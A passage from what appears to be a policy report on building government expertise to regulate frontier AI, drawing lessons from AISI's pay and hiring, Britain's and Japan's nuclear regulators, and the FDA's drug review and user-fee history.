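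Slackers leave for better pay after the first period, so they never bother to learn. Rearranged slightly, the condition for a zealot to become an expert is:

G₁ + p × (G₂ − (w − r)) > c

Here c is the cost of becoming an expert, and G₁ is the zealot's gain from making better-informed policy in the first period. G₂ is the zealot's gain from still being there as an expert in the second period, rather than leaving decisions to a replacement. The outside wage is w, the government wage is r, and p is the chance that an official who wants to stay can do so.

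Suppose c is 10, G₁ is 6, G₂ is 8 and the pay gap, w − r, is 3. The condition becomes 6 + 5p > 10, so the zealot will study only if the chance of staying is above 80%. With no chance of staying, the gain is 6 and the cost is 10, so nobody studies. If the pay gap rises to 5, the left side cannot exceed 9, so even a completely secure job would not lead the zealot to study.

The legislature gives no freedom to officials it expects to remain ignorant, because it could choose a policy just as well itself. It may give freedom to experts, although they will use some of it to pursue their own aims. There are two possible results, neither of which gives the legislature neutral experts who simply carry out its wishes. In a "regime of clerkship", no officials become experts and all of them leave. Under "politicized competence", the zealots become experts and stay, because they have secure jobs and some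 say over policies they care about.

The model does not include job rotation, but rotation could be represented by a low p. British officials have very secure jobs but cannot count on staying with one subject. For knowledge that is useful only in one post, moving to another subject has much the same effect as losing the job. Knowledge of how Whitehall works remains useful after the move. If Gailmard and Patty are right, ambitious officials in a rotating service will sensibly become experts in how government works and learn just enough about each subject to get by. This is close to what the Fulton Committee described in 1968, although no one has shown that the model explains it, and the paper contains no statistical test.

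AI may also not fit one of the assumptions behind Gailmard and Patty's results. Only part of an expert's knowledge has to be tied to the job, but expertise must not raise outside pay so much that "slackers", the officials with no interest in policy, start acquiring it. In AI, such a person could reasonably spend two years at a government institute learning to test frontier models and then use that skill to get a better-paid job at a company. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this line of work and found that an agency needs quite different pay and promotion rules when its staff's expertise is valuable in the private sector. A government may therefore find it easier to attract AI specialists than to keep them.

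Lower pay does seem to select for commitment at the AI Security Institute. In a July 2026 job advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the institute seeks people "motivated by the mission" of making frontier AI safe and offers them influence on policy and freedom to pursue their own research. Ministers should expect such people to have opinions about AI risk. That shouldn't rule them out, but it makes it useful to have others who can question their conclusions.

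### Paying above the scale

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays researchers more without changing the civil service pay scale by adding an unrestricted "technical talent allowance", paid monthly with their ordinary base salary. In 2025, the top level in its *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* advertisement had a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, so the allowance made up more than half of the £145,000 total. AISI keeps these jobs outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

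The top total was still £145,000 in July 2026. The base had risen to £74,605, but AISI had cut the allowance to £70,395, and inflation had reduced the total's real value. The higher base did increase AISI's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base salary only, or about £21,600 a year at the top level. The same rate on the full £145,000 would give about £42,000.

The table compares AISI's 2026 range with figures for the EU AI Office and the United States. The EU figures come from Transformer, a publication that covers AI. The US figures come from *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the Trump administration and wants the government to hire more AI experts. The dollar amounts for AISI use the 2025 exchange rate in Transformer's article.

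| Employer | Annual pay | What else affects the offer |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $88,000 to $196,000) for most offers | Employer pension contribution on base salary |
| EU AI Office, 2025 | $55,000 to $120,000 | Very little tax |
| US federal government, 2025 | Up to $195,200 on the general scale; up to $250,600 on the executive scale | Staff may have to sell shares in technology companies |
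| AI companies | Median above $500,000 for software engineers | Technical staff at the top companies can easily earn seven figures |

AISI's top salary is almost the same as the ceiling on the main US federal scale, despite AISI's reputation for paying well. AISI got around a much lower British scale. A software engineer on $500,000 who joined AISI at its top level would take a pay cut of about 60%. An academic might get a rise, and the EU AI Office's salaries are also decent by university standards, so governments have a better chance of recruiting from universities than from companies.

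The public bodies also compete with each other for staff. At least two people left the EU AI Office for AISI in 2025, and AISI had earlier lost a researcher to the office's safety unit. When Transformer published its report that year, the office had not hired a head for that unit or a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. Low pay, slow hiring and the citizenship rule were all causes, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

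Conflict-of-interest rules also make recruitment harder in the United States, as the America First Policy Institute points out. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, and a researcher who joins the government may have to sell most of them. But a tester who owns a large stake in a company is a poor choice to judge its models. Some other obstacles are easier to remove. Agencies can already fill technical AI jobs through "direct hire", which skips most of the usual ranking procedures, and the federal personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above the normal ceiling. The institute thinks attracting suitable candidates is now harder than selecting them.

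Governments are unlikely to match AI companies' pay, and they probably don't need to. They need enough good people who would accept $196,000 for this work but refuse $100,000, and the allowance is a sensible way to recruit them. The allowance helps less with retention, because researchers become more valuable to the companies with each year at AISI while the top of the pay range stays the same.

### Hiring by exception

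The allowance did not speed up hiring. In 2024 AISI took that problem to the Civil Service Commission, which can exempt a department from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's parent department argued that the team's work was urgent and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

The Commission agreed to try what it calls "class approvals". Each one let AISI hire a small number of people for an agreed type of job, provided it assessed candidates in an agreed way, including several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, then allowed AISI more exceptions, and has since extended the method to other organisations. AISI still fills other jobs by open competition.

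Hiring without open competition can lead to patronage. This is a real risk in frontier AI, where many of the leading researchers already know each other and a recruiter may think first of former colleagues. The Civil Service Commission says it has not lowered standards, and points to the interviews, its own monitoring and its publication of exceptions. The interviews should keep out people who can't do the work, but they protect less against favouritism, because a friend of the recruiter might pass every test while an equally good stranger never hears about the job. The Commission publishes exceptions only at Pay Band 2 (director grade) and above, which probably leaves out most researchers. It could publish totals for posts below that grade without naming anyone.

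The Commission designed the scheme, so its favourable account is unsurprising. The account includes no figures for how long AISI now takes to hire someone or how many of these recruits have stayed.

Paying specialists more may also annoy their colleagues. At AISI's top level, a researcher could earn nearly twice as much as a policy official on the same base salary. Only 31.7% of civil servants were satisfied with their pay and benefits in 2024, so some resentment would be unsurprising. The best argument for the higher pay is that the alternatives can cost more. Cat Little, the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs that replacing 7,000 digital contractors and consultants with permanent staff could save up to £500 million a year, according to Civil Service World's *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs*. That is up to about £71,000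 per post. These are mostly ordinary technology jobs, but a department that refuses to pay a scarce specialist above the scale may well end up paying a contractor even more. Keeping the allowance separate from the base salary also makes it fairly clear that AISI is paying for skill rather than rank.

The fixed term is harder to defend. Exceptions to open competition let departments hire specialists, but only for a limited period. In Gailmard and Patty's terms, the government has made hiring easier by making recruits less likely to stay. This matters less for skills researchers already have, such as training a model or getting past its safeguards, than for what they can only learn inside AISI, including how its simulated networks work, what earlier models did in them, and which officials need to hear about a bad result. AISI could encourage these recruits to compete for permanent posts before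 their terms run out, but they would then face the open competition that the exception let them skip.

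## Nuclear safety and the permanent specialist inspectorate

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, has largely solved the problem of keeping its specialists. It lost 6.1% of its staff in 2025/26, mostly through retirement and resignation, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). At that rate the average employee would stay for about 16 years. The civil service lost a similar share, but many of the officials who stayed will have moved to a different subject, while ONR inspectors who stay continue to work on nuclear safety.

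Britain took more than fifty years to build its permanent nuclear inspectorate. For the first fifteen years, its inspectors worked inside ministries that promoted nuclear power, as Japan's did before the Fukushima accident.

### From the Windscale fire to a separate regulator

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and released radioactive material over the surrounding area. The UK Atomic Energy Authority both ran the reactor and supervised its safety. An inquiry under Sir Alexander Fleck led to a 1959 law that created a licensing system, according to History of OSH, a website about the history of workplace safety. The fire was probably not the only cause. Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years* says that the proposal for an independent inspectorate predated the fire, and that the fire hastened its creation.

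In July 1958, while the government was preparing the law, a minister assured MPs that the Authority's own Safety Branch was growing stronger (Hansard's *HC Deb 14 July 1958*). The law then exempted the Authority, whose reactor had burned, from licensing.

The inspectorate started work in 1960 inside the Ministry of Power and moved to the Ministry of Technology in 1968 (The National Archives, *Records of the Inspectorate of Nuclear Installations and successors*). Both ministries wanted nuclear power to succeed, but ministers also had advice from a safety committee that Fleck chaired (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 June 1960*). In 1975 the inspectors joined the new Health and Safety Executive, which regulated workplaces in general and did not promote nuclear power.

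The move gave them some distance from the industry but no control over pay. In the 2000s the inspectorate competed with nuclear companies for experienced engineers and struggled to fill its posts just as ministers were planning new reactors. The government turned it into ONR in 2011, at first as an agency of the Health and Safety Executive. In April 2014 ONR became a statutory corporation, a legally separate public body that employs its own staff.

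ONR still recruits on merit through open competition and follows government guidance on senior pay. But it can raise specialists' pay as they become more competent, without making them change jobs, and it runs retention schemes for scarce skills. Median pay, including bonuses, was £87,184 in 2025/26, and a quarter of staff earned more than about £107,800. Pay, pensions and payroll taxes came to £76.5 million, or roughly £116,000 per full-time post. ONR recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, so when the industry grows it can hire more inspectors without winning the money from another department's budget. However, a regulator funded by fees may hesitate to upset the firms that pay them.

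ONR had an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025/26, down from 668 the year before. It says staff departures caused no concern about capacity, but it also reports a skills shortage across the nuclear industry. It paid consultants to help it retain knowledge when people leave. ONR concedes that unstable leadership and gaps in capability made it less effective that year, though its internal reviewers found nothing significant that undermined confidence in its regulatory decisions.

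The head of ONR is both chief executive and chief nuclear inspector. Whitehall traditionally kept its experts "on tap, but not on top", but an expert leads ONR. A young inspector can therefore aim for the highest job without leaving the field.

### Licence, safety case and challenge

Under the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, a company needs a licence to build or run a reactor on a particular site. The licence carries 36 standard conditions on matters such as training, maintenance and emergency plans. The company must also produce a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that its planned work on the site will be safe enough.

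A safety case for a reactor lists what could go wrong, from a burst pipe to an earthquake. For each fault, the company must show how the plant would shut down, cool its fuel and contain the radioactivity. It must also argue that the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further precaution would cost grossly more than the extra safety is worth. The company must update the case as the plant ages or is modified.

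ONR's inspectors then look for weak points in the safety case. They include specialists in metals, earthquakes, control software and human error. They can't redo every calculation, so they sample the parts that matter most for safety, question the assumptions and sometimes commission independent calculations. They also visit the site to check that the plant matches the document. If the case doesn't convince them, ONR can refuse permission for the next step, and the delay gives the company a strong reason to answer properly. The risk reports that AI developers publish look a little like safety cases, but developers don't need a British inspector to accept one before they put a model on sale.

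Deciding whether a reactor is safe to restart can take more than two years. In 2018 EDF, the operator of Hunterston B in Scotland, inspected the ageing graphite core of one of the station's reactors and found more cracks than the existing safety case allowed. EDF had to show that the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would still drop into a cracked core during a severe earthquake. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) did not let the reactor restart until August 2020, and then only for a limited period. An official on a two-year posting could have arrived after the shutdown and left before the decision.

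Much of the work consists of keeping up pressure on the same site for years, and judging its progress depends on somebody remembering what the company promised last time. ONR places sites under routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced attention. It set the Sellafield nuclear complex seven outcomes to achieve in cyber security. After checking them in November 2025, it moved Sellafield's cyber security from significantly enhanced to enhanced attention and agreed five more outcomes for the next two years. In the same year, it moved the ageing Hartlepool power station up to significantly enhanced attention.

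### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

From 2001 Japan's main nuclear safety regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which was independent of both the government and the industry. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and reported in 2012 that the disaster was clearly man-made. It found that the regulators and Tokyo Electric, the plant's operator, had swapped roles, and that the regulators had become captives of the industry. It said this happened because the regulators knew less than the companies, they feared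 lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe, and the safety agency, NISA, was part of the ministry that wanted the reactors running.

The inquiry's best example dates from 1993, when the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all mains and backup alternating-current power. The inquiry found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had got the power companies to write the justification. The regulators never changed this position, and in 2011 such a loss left the operators with very few ways to cool the reactors.

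After the attacks of September 2001, the US regulator required every nuclear plant to keep equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. Japan's regulator, NISA, knew about these measures but did not pass them on to the country's power companies. The Diet's commission thought that sharing them might have prevented the accident.

Ignorance only partly explains NISA's failure to act, and excellent engineers in the same ministry might have kept quiet too. By 2006 NISA and Tokyo Electric understood that a tsunami higher than the site's ground level would cut off all power. NISA knew the company was putting off the work but never gave it a clear order. NISA also tolerated a delay in Tokyo Electric's earthquake safety review. The review was due by June 2009, but the company internally pushed the date back to January 2016.

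The commission blamed weak expertise and weak independence, but its evidence cannot really separate their effects. The two probably reinforced each other. Tokyo Electric justified delay by saying that the science on rare events was too uncertain, and a regulator that couldn't judge that argument had an easy excuse to accept it.

Job rotation made the problem worse because the ministry both promoted and regulated reactors. An official who delayed a reactor might next have to work for the people who wanted it open.

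The commission also blamed wider Japanese employment practices, such as recruiting graduates once a year, promoting them by seniority and employing them for life. It said these practices produced officials who saw their mission as following precedent and protecting their organisation. This is more an interpretation than a finding. ONR's staff also have long careers, so permanent employment can't be enough to cause capture. But ONR's inspectors spend those careers in regulation, whereas NISA's officials made their careers in a ministry with other priorities.

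Japan's government responded by planning a new agency. Two nuclear engineers, Morimoto and Sawada, argued in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body* that improving the expertise of the regulator's senior managers was urgent and reorganisation was not. The Diet's commission wanted a new organisation but warned that changing the people or the name would not prevent another accident.

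### Starting again in 2012

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2012. It is formally attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners make their own decisions. Specialists can reach the top here as well. According to the NRA's *Profile of Commissioners*, Dr Yamanaka, who became chairman in 2022, had spent his career researching nuclear fuel.

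The new law included a "no-return rule", which stops the authority's staff from going back to the parts of government that promote nuclear power. The Diet's commission had wanted the rule to apply from the start and without exceptions, but the law allowed some exceptions for the first five years. An ambitious official who can't return to the old ministry has less reason to please it and more reason to become good at regulation. The rule probably also puts some people off joining.

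NISA had relied on a separate public body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for much of its technical work, including safety analyses and some inspections. The NRA absorbed JNES in March 2014, which put several hundred engineers and analysts in the same organisation as the officials who made the decisions.

Formal reform did not immediately produce good inspectors in Japan. In January 2016 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, found the country's inspection system complex and rigid. The team's leader said inspectors should be able to go where they wanted at any time. According to Claims Journal (2016), a Japanese regulator admitted that an IAEA team had raised the issue in 2007 and that Japan had done nothing about it.

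Training was a large part of the problem. Almost five years after the accident, Japan had 150 inspection staff who took a two-week course, while the United States had about 1,000 inspectors with two years of training each, according to Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review*. The NRA promised to nearly double its inspection staff. It also planned to send five inspectors to train at the US regulator, including at its technical centre in Tennessee (Insurance Journal, 2016).

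An IAEA team returned in January 2020 and concluded that Japan had strengthened its inspections, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan* reported. But the new inspection system did not start until that April, so the team could judge the preparations better than the results. The IAEA sent another full mission in early 2026, and the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) dates the final report to May. Japan's ambassador, Atsushi Kaifu (2026), told the IAEA's board in March that the mission had seen "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership", though this is Japan's own account of its review and deserves some caution.

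Ten years after the accident, a private inquiry, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, criticised "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks, the operator completes them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. The alternative is to set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and let the operator work out how to meet it, which is closer to how Britain's safety cases work. This approach is more demanding for inspectors, because they have to judge an argument instead of ticking off a list.

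The strongest evidence that the reform worked is the NRA's decision in November 2024 to reject an application to restart a reactor at Tsuruga, because the operator could not rule out an active earthquake fault beneath it. This was the first rejection under the rules Japan adopted after Fukushima. NISA had let Tokyo Electric use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, whereas the NRA treated it as grounds for refusing the restart.

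The rule against returning does not stop people coming in from the industry. In 2026 CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, complained that the NRA was taking staff on secondment from organisations it regulates and putting them in its licensing department. CNIC is a hostile source, but the gap is real, because a secondee who expects to go back has much the same conflict of interest as a NISA official had.

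Britain has moved its regulator closer to the department responsible for energy. From 2014 ONR reported to Parliament through the Department for Work and Pensions. This arrangement, inherited from the Health and Safety Executive, was odd but useful because that department had no stake in nuclear power. In July 2026 the government announced that ONR would instead report through the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero from 1 August (ONR, 2026). That department wants new reactors built. ONR keeps its own staff, chief inspector and legal powers, so it remains far from NISA's position, but the department's influence over matters such as budgets and board appointments deserves watching.

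### Outside experts and the intelligent customer

Even a large regulator can't employ a specialist in everything. Many countries therefore have a technical support organisation, a body that does research and analysis for the regulator but doesn't make the decisions. JNES was one, and the best known was France's Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN). IRSN had about 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as the regulator it advised, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN).

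An advantage of the French split was that IRSN published its technical opinions, so outsiders could see when ASN departed from them. But two organisations had to deal with each file, and the government wanted faster decisions as it prepared to build new reactors. It announced a merger in February 2023. Many IRSN staff protested and parliament rejected the plan that spring, but a law passed in 2024 merged the two bodies on 1 January 2025. The law requires the merged regulator to keep the people who assess a file distinct from those who decide on it.

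It is too early to say whether the merger has improved or harmed safety decisions. The old split had some of the weaknesses that Fulton found in Whitehall's separate hierarchies. But a merged body can more easily hide disagreements between its experts and its leaders, so it should keep publishing the technical advice.

The regulator has to be an intelligent customer for outside experts' work, wherever those experts are based. Under IAEA standards, a regulator can take outside advice but remains responsible for the decision. ONR also expects the companies it regulates to be intelligent customers when they use contractors. ONR inherited this concern partly from a 1998 safety audit of Dounreay, a nuclear research site in northern Scotland. The auditors found that the Atomic Energy Authority had weakened its own ability to manage the site by handing so much work to contractors.

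The same mistake is harder to notice at a regulator, because a regulator does not run a plant that might visibly go wrong. In 1993, power companies drafted a text for Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission. The commission could presumably read it, but needed people who could have written a different one.

### How much of this would work for AI

Nuclear regulators had time to train their inspectors. Reactors run for decades, so someone who learned in 1990 how a British gas-cooled reactor behaves could still use that knowledge in 2026. New designs arrive slowly too. ONR began assessing Rolls-Royce's small reactor in 2022 and was still on the last of three steps in the spring of 2026.

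AI testers do not have that long. Suppose a government had recruited a generalist in April 2024 and trained them for two years, as the US nuclear regulator does. By the end of the course, models were solving most of the AISI hacking puzzles that no model could solve at the start. What the recruit had learned about questioning evidence or securing a test environment would still have been useful, but much of what they had learned about particular models would have been out of date.

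Nuclear inspectors also draw on knowledge that no single company controls. Universities teach reactor physics, and engineers can gain experience in navies, research laboratories or rival firms. Regulators can share their work on a design, as ONR does with its American and Canadian counterparts. Companies keep some details of their reactors secret, but the same physics applies to all of them. In frontier AI, much of the important knowledge concerns how a company trained a particular model, which the company often keeps secret.

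The methods for assessing AI are also less mature. A nuclear inspector can expect a fairly precise answer about whether a steel vessel will survive a given pressure, but no comparable calculation can show whether a model has aims its makers did not intend. If a government required AI companies to submit safety cases now, its inspectors would often have no agreed way to tell a good case from a bad one. The requirement would still have some value, because inspectors could reject a case that failed to support its own conclusion.

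The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because Japan's regulators had five years after 2006 to act on a danger they understood, in an industry whose technology barely changed, and still failed to prevent the disaster. The features that seem to have helped at ONR and the NRA depend little on how fast the technology changes: pay that rewards staying, a specialist in charge, a career path that does not lead back to the ministry promoting the industry, and the power to refuse approval while the company waits. A government could give all of these to an AI regulator fairly soon.

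The nuclear inspector's long career is harder to copy. An inspector who spent 16 years checking AI models without ever building or studying one would probably lose touch with the field well before those years were over. A permanent AI inspectorate would have to give its staff time and computing power for their own research. It would also have to bring in newer people regularly while keeping enough long-serving staff to remember what each company had promised.

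## Medicines regulation: compulsory evidence, fees and outside committees

A medicines regulator starts in much the same position as an official reading an AI company's risk report. The company made the product, ran nearly all the tests and holds nearly all the data. But a company can't sell a new drug in the United States or Britain until the regulator has seen and accepted those data. The United States adopted this requirement after two drug disasters, and Britain did so after trying a voluntary system for eight years.

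### One reviewer and thalidomide

In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling without FDA approval if the agency raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

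Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the agency in 1960 as one of what the FDA calls "just a handful of medical officers" who reviewed these applications. One of her first was for thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Kelsey thought the evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, despite constant pressure from the company. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, she and a few colleagues held out from September 1960 to November 1961, when the drug was on sale in more than 20 countries. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts more than 2,500 affected babies in Germany and 17 in the United States.

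Kelsey read the company's file on thalidomide, saw that it did not support the claim of safety, and had the legal power to make the company wait. Doctors abroad, not Kelsey, discovered that the drug harmed babies.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Requiring proof of effectiveness was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but proper trials make a company's claims much easier to test and also produce better evidence about harm. The FDA then used the new standard, with some outside help, to remove many ineffective older drugs from the market.

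The political scientist Daniel Carpenter gives the best-known explanation of how the FDA became so powerful. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that its power rested on what Congress, doctors, companies and the courts believed about its competence and its willingness to protect the public. Thalidomide strengthened those beliefs, which helped the agency win more legal power. Because it could refuse a drug, companies paid close attention to its scientific opinions, even informal ones, and its staff came to define what counted as a proper trial. That work made them more expert, which added to the agency's reputation.

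This is the history of one agency, so it is hard to prove that the FDA's power came from its reputation and not simply from the law. The order of events gives Carpenter some support. He shows that FDA reviewers had begun before 1962 to consider whether drugs worked, and Kelsey's refusal also came before the stronger law. But Kelsey would have achieved little without the weaker law of 1938.

A reputation for protecting the public can also make a regulator too cautious. Woodcock and Junod write in *PDUFA Lays the Foundation*, the FDA's own history of its fees, that after thalidomide the agency took a risk only when it approved a drug. Everybody would know whom to blame if the drug was dangerous, but patients who died while the agency delayed a good drug were much less visible. That changed somewhat in the 1980s, when people with AIDS protested outside the FDA's headquarters.

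### How the FDA reviews a new drug

Suppose a company wants to sell a new drug for heart failure. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for human trials. The company normally starts with a small group to study safety and dose, and ends with large trials that compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company and the FDA can agree beforehand on the endpoint, the outcome that decides whether the trial succeeded, perhaps deaths and hospital admissions over two years. Fixing the endpoint early stops the company from later picking whichever result looks best.

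The application contains the trial results (including data on individual patients), the animal studies, manufacturing details and the proposed label. The FDA first checks whether the application is complete enough to review, and can refuse to accept it if it is not. If the FDA then decides that the drug would be a significant advance on existing treatments, it gives the application a faster "priority" review.

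Doctors on the review team weigh the drug's benefits to patients against its harms. Statisticians rerun the company's main analyses from the patient data, pharmacologists and toxicologists read the animal studies, and chemists examine how the company makes the drug. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. A project manager keeps the review on schedule.

In difficult cases, the FDA can put questions to a committee of outside experts, mostly academics and practising doctors, who usually debate and vote in public. Since 2007 the agency has had to give its reasons when it does not consult a committee about a drug with a wholly new active ingredient. The committee only advises, and a senior FDA official, usually a doctor or scientist, signs the decision.

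The official can approve the drug or send the company a letter listing what is wrong. The company may then try again. The FDA considers a drug safe if its risks are reasonable given the expected benefit, according to GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors.

An FDA statistician who doubts a summary can recalculate it from the patients' records. METR had much less evidence to work with in its October 2026 review, which relied on Anthropic's own account.

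### When companies began to pay

For decades the FDA did not want to charge drug companies fees. In a 1983 study it warned that fees might make the public doubt its objectivity, that companies would expect more influence over reviews, and that the agency would become "very dependent" on the income. Senator Ted Kennedy feared that the industry would come to control the agency.

By then, the FDA was short of money and reviews were slow. Companies submitted unfinished applications, sometimes with blank pages for results still to come, because they knew nobody would read them for a while. A badly assembled application could take six or seven years. Gerald Mossinghoff, who led the drug companies' trade association, had previously run the Patent Office, which was funded by fees. His members agreed to pay if the money came on top of the FDA's normal budget and went only to reviewing medicines. Getting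 a drug approved even one month sooner was worth more to a company than the fee.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 set up fees for applications, factories and products already on sale. In return, the FDA agreed to approve or reject priority drugs within six months and others within twelve.

| | 1993 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time posts in drug and biologic review | About 1,300 | About 2,300 |
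| Share of review spending paid by fees | 7% | Nearly 50% |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months | 14 months |

The improvement was uneven. Approval times for standard drugs with a wholly new ingredient rose from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 months in 2001. By 2012 fees provided 52% of the funding for the FDA's human drugs programme (a slightly different measure) and supported more than 2,000 posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*.

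The money did not solve the FDA's problem with keeping staff. New reviewers took about two years to become productive, and then, FDA officials complained, companies began to "cherry pick our best" and double their pay. The GAO found that most scientific occupations in drug review had higher attrition than the same occupations in other federal health agencies. It also thought the heavier workload might be reducing training. AISI likewise loses staff to AI companies, and the FDA's experience suggests that a bigger budget helps a regulator replace specialists more than it helps keep them.

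### Did fees and deadlines make drugs less safe?

Consumer groups began to worry when companies withdrew several recently approved drugs in the late 1990s. The rate of safety withdrawals rose only slightly after the fees began, from 3.10% of drugs approved in the eight years before to 3.47% of those approved in the eight years after. Within the later period, the GAO found a sharper rise, from 1.56% of drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 to 5.34% of those approved from 1997 to 2000. The FDA objected that the numbers were too small to show any real increase.

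The FDA had a point. The GAO's percentages are consistent with two withdrawals out of 128 drugs in the first four years and seven out of 131 in the next four. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a rise that large about one time in ten. Some withdrawals also had little to do with the speed of review, because doctors and patients had used the drugs wrongly. But the newer drugs had been on sale for less time, so more of them might still have been withdrawn later.

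The evidence on deadlines is better. Carpenter and three colleagues found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that FDA approvals clustered just before review deadlines, and that drugs approved then later had more withdrawals and serious safety warnings than others. Difficult drugs may take longest to review, which could explain part of the pattern. Still, a fixed testing period for AI models could create a similar risk, because reviewers who have doubts near the deadline may dismiss them.

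The fees also changed what the FDA spent its time on. The first two versions of the fee law did not let it spend the money on monitoring drugs after approval, even though trials inevitably miss some harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of not appearing among 3,000 patients. Congress did not let the FDA use fees for this monitoring until 2002, and the agency then planned to spend about $71 million on it over five years. Meanwhile, activities that earned no drug fees, such as food safety, got a smaller share of the budget.

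The FDA says in its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Performance Reports* that it sped up reviews without compromising its standards. The agency has an interest in saying so, but critics have not shown that companies bought approvals, and a company pays its application fee whether or not the drug is approved. The more convincing complaint is that the industry negotiated over the goals, so the FDA got money for the things the industry wanted done faster. An AI regulator could charge fees and avoid this problem if the government set the priorities itself and let the regulator spend the money on monitoring from the start.

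The fees introduced in 1992 did not make the FDA's income secure. Before then, arguments in Congress over the annual budget sometimes led the agency to warn staff of layoffs. The fee law has to be renewed every five years, and BIO (2026), a trade association for biotechnology companies, recalls that the agency has prepared layoff notices for thousands of reviewers as past deadlines approached. The current law expires at the end of September 2027.

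### The cuts of 2025

The FDA lost far more people in 2025 than it had lost through any lapse in fees. The Trump administration laid off nearly 20% of the agency's workforce, according to Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026), although Congress blocked most of a proposed budget cut. Others took early retirement. Robert Califf, who ran the agency under Presidents Obama and Biden, says in *Federal Service* (2026) that the final numbers are unclear but that the FDA has lost several thousand employees.

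Califf, a critic of the cuts, says that the remaining staff are mostly meeting the deadlines attached to the fees and that basic decisions about drugs are sound. The damage is in less visible work. Companies can no longer get as much advice from experienced reviewers while they develop a drug, and the teams that inspect factories and monitor products already on sale are depleted. The deadlines seem to have protected the work they applied to, but to have done some harm to the agency's other work.

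Rebuilding is slow, and in November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Its leadership was also unsettled. After the commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned, Trump nominated Heidi Overton in August, but on 1 December the agency again got an acting commissioner, Sara Brenner (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The FDA had also quietly shelved Makary's controversial scheme for very fast reviews, according to Liu (2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

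In 2025 the FDA lost many of the staff who knew when to refuse a drug, although it kept the legal power to do so. On Carpenter's account, a reputation built over decades should give an agency some protection from politicians, but the FDA's reputation did not protect its staff.

### Britain's voluntary committee

Thalidomide was on sale in Britain until December 1961. In 1963 Richard Crossman, Labour's health spokesman, complained that companies could sell a drug "however inadequately tested" without satisfying anyone independent (quoted by the campaign group Social Audit). The government was already reviewing the law but expected new legislation to take a long time, so in April 1963 ministers accepted a proposal for an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs without legal powers (Hansard, 1963). Two members of the group that proposed it dissented, arguing that a voluntary scheme would not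 be enough.

The committee's members were part-timers, mostly practising doctors, and its first chairman, Sir Derrick Dunlop, had been a professor in Edinburgh. A small full-time staff of doctors, known as assessors, first reviewed the company's data on a drug's chemistry, pharmacology and tests on animals and people. An assessor who found a gap could ring the company's medical director that day instead of waiting for a meeting and an official letter. The committee then decided whether the drug could go into trials and, later, whether the company could market it.

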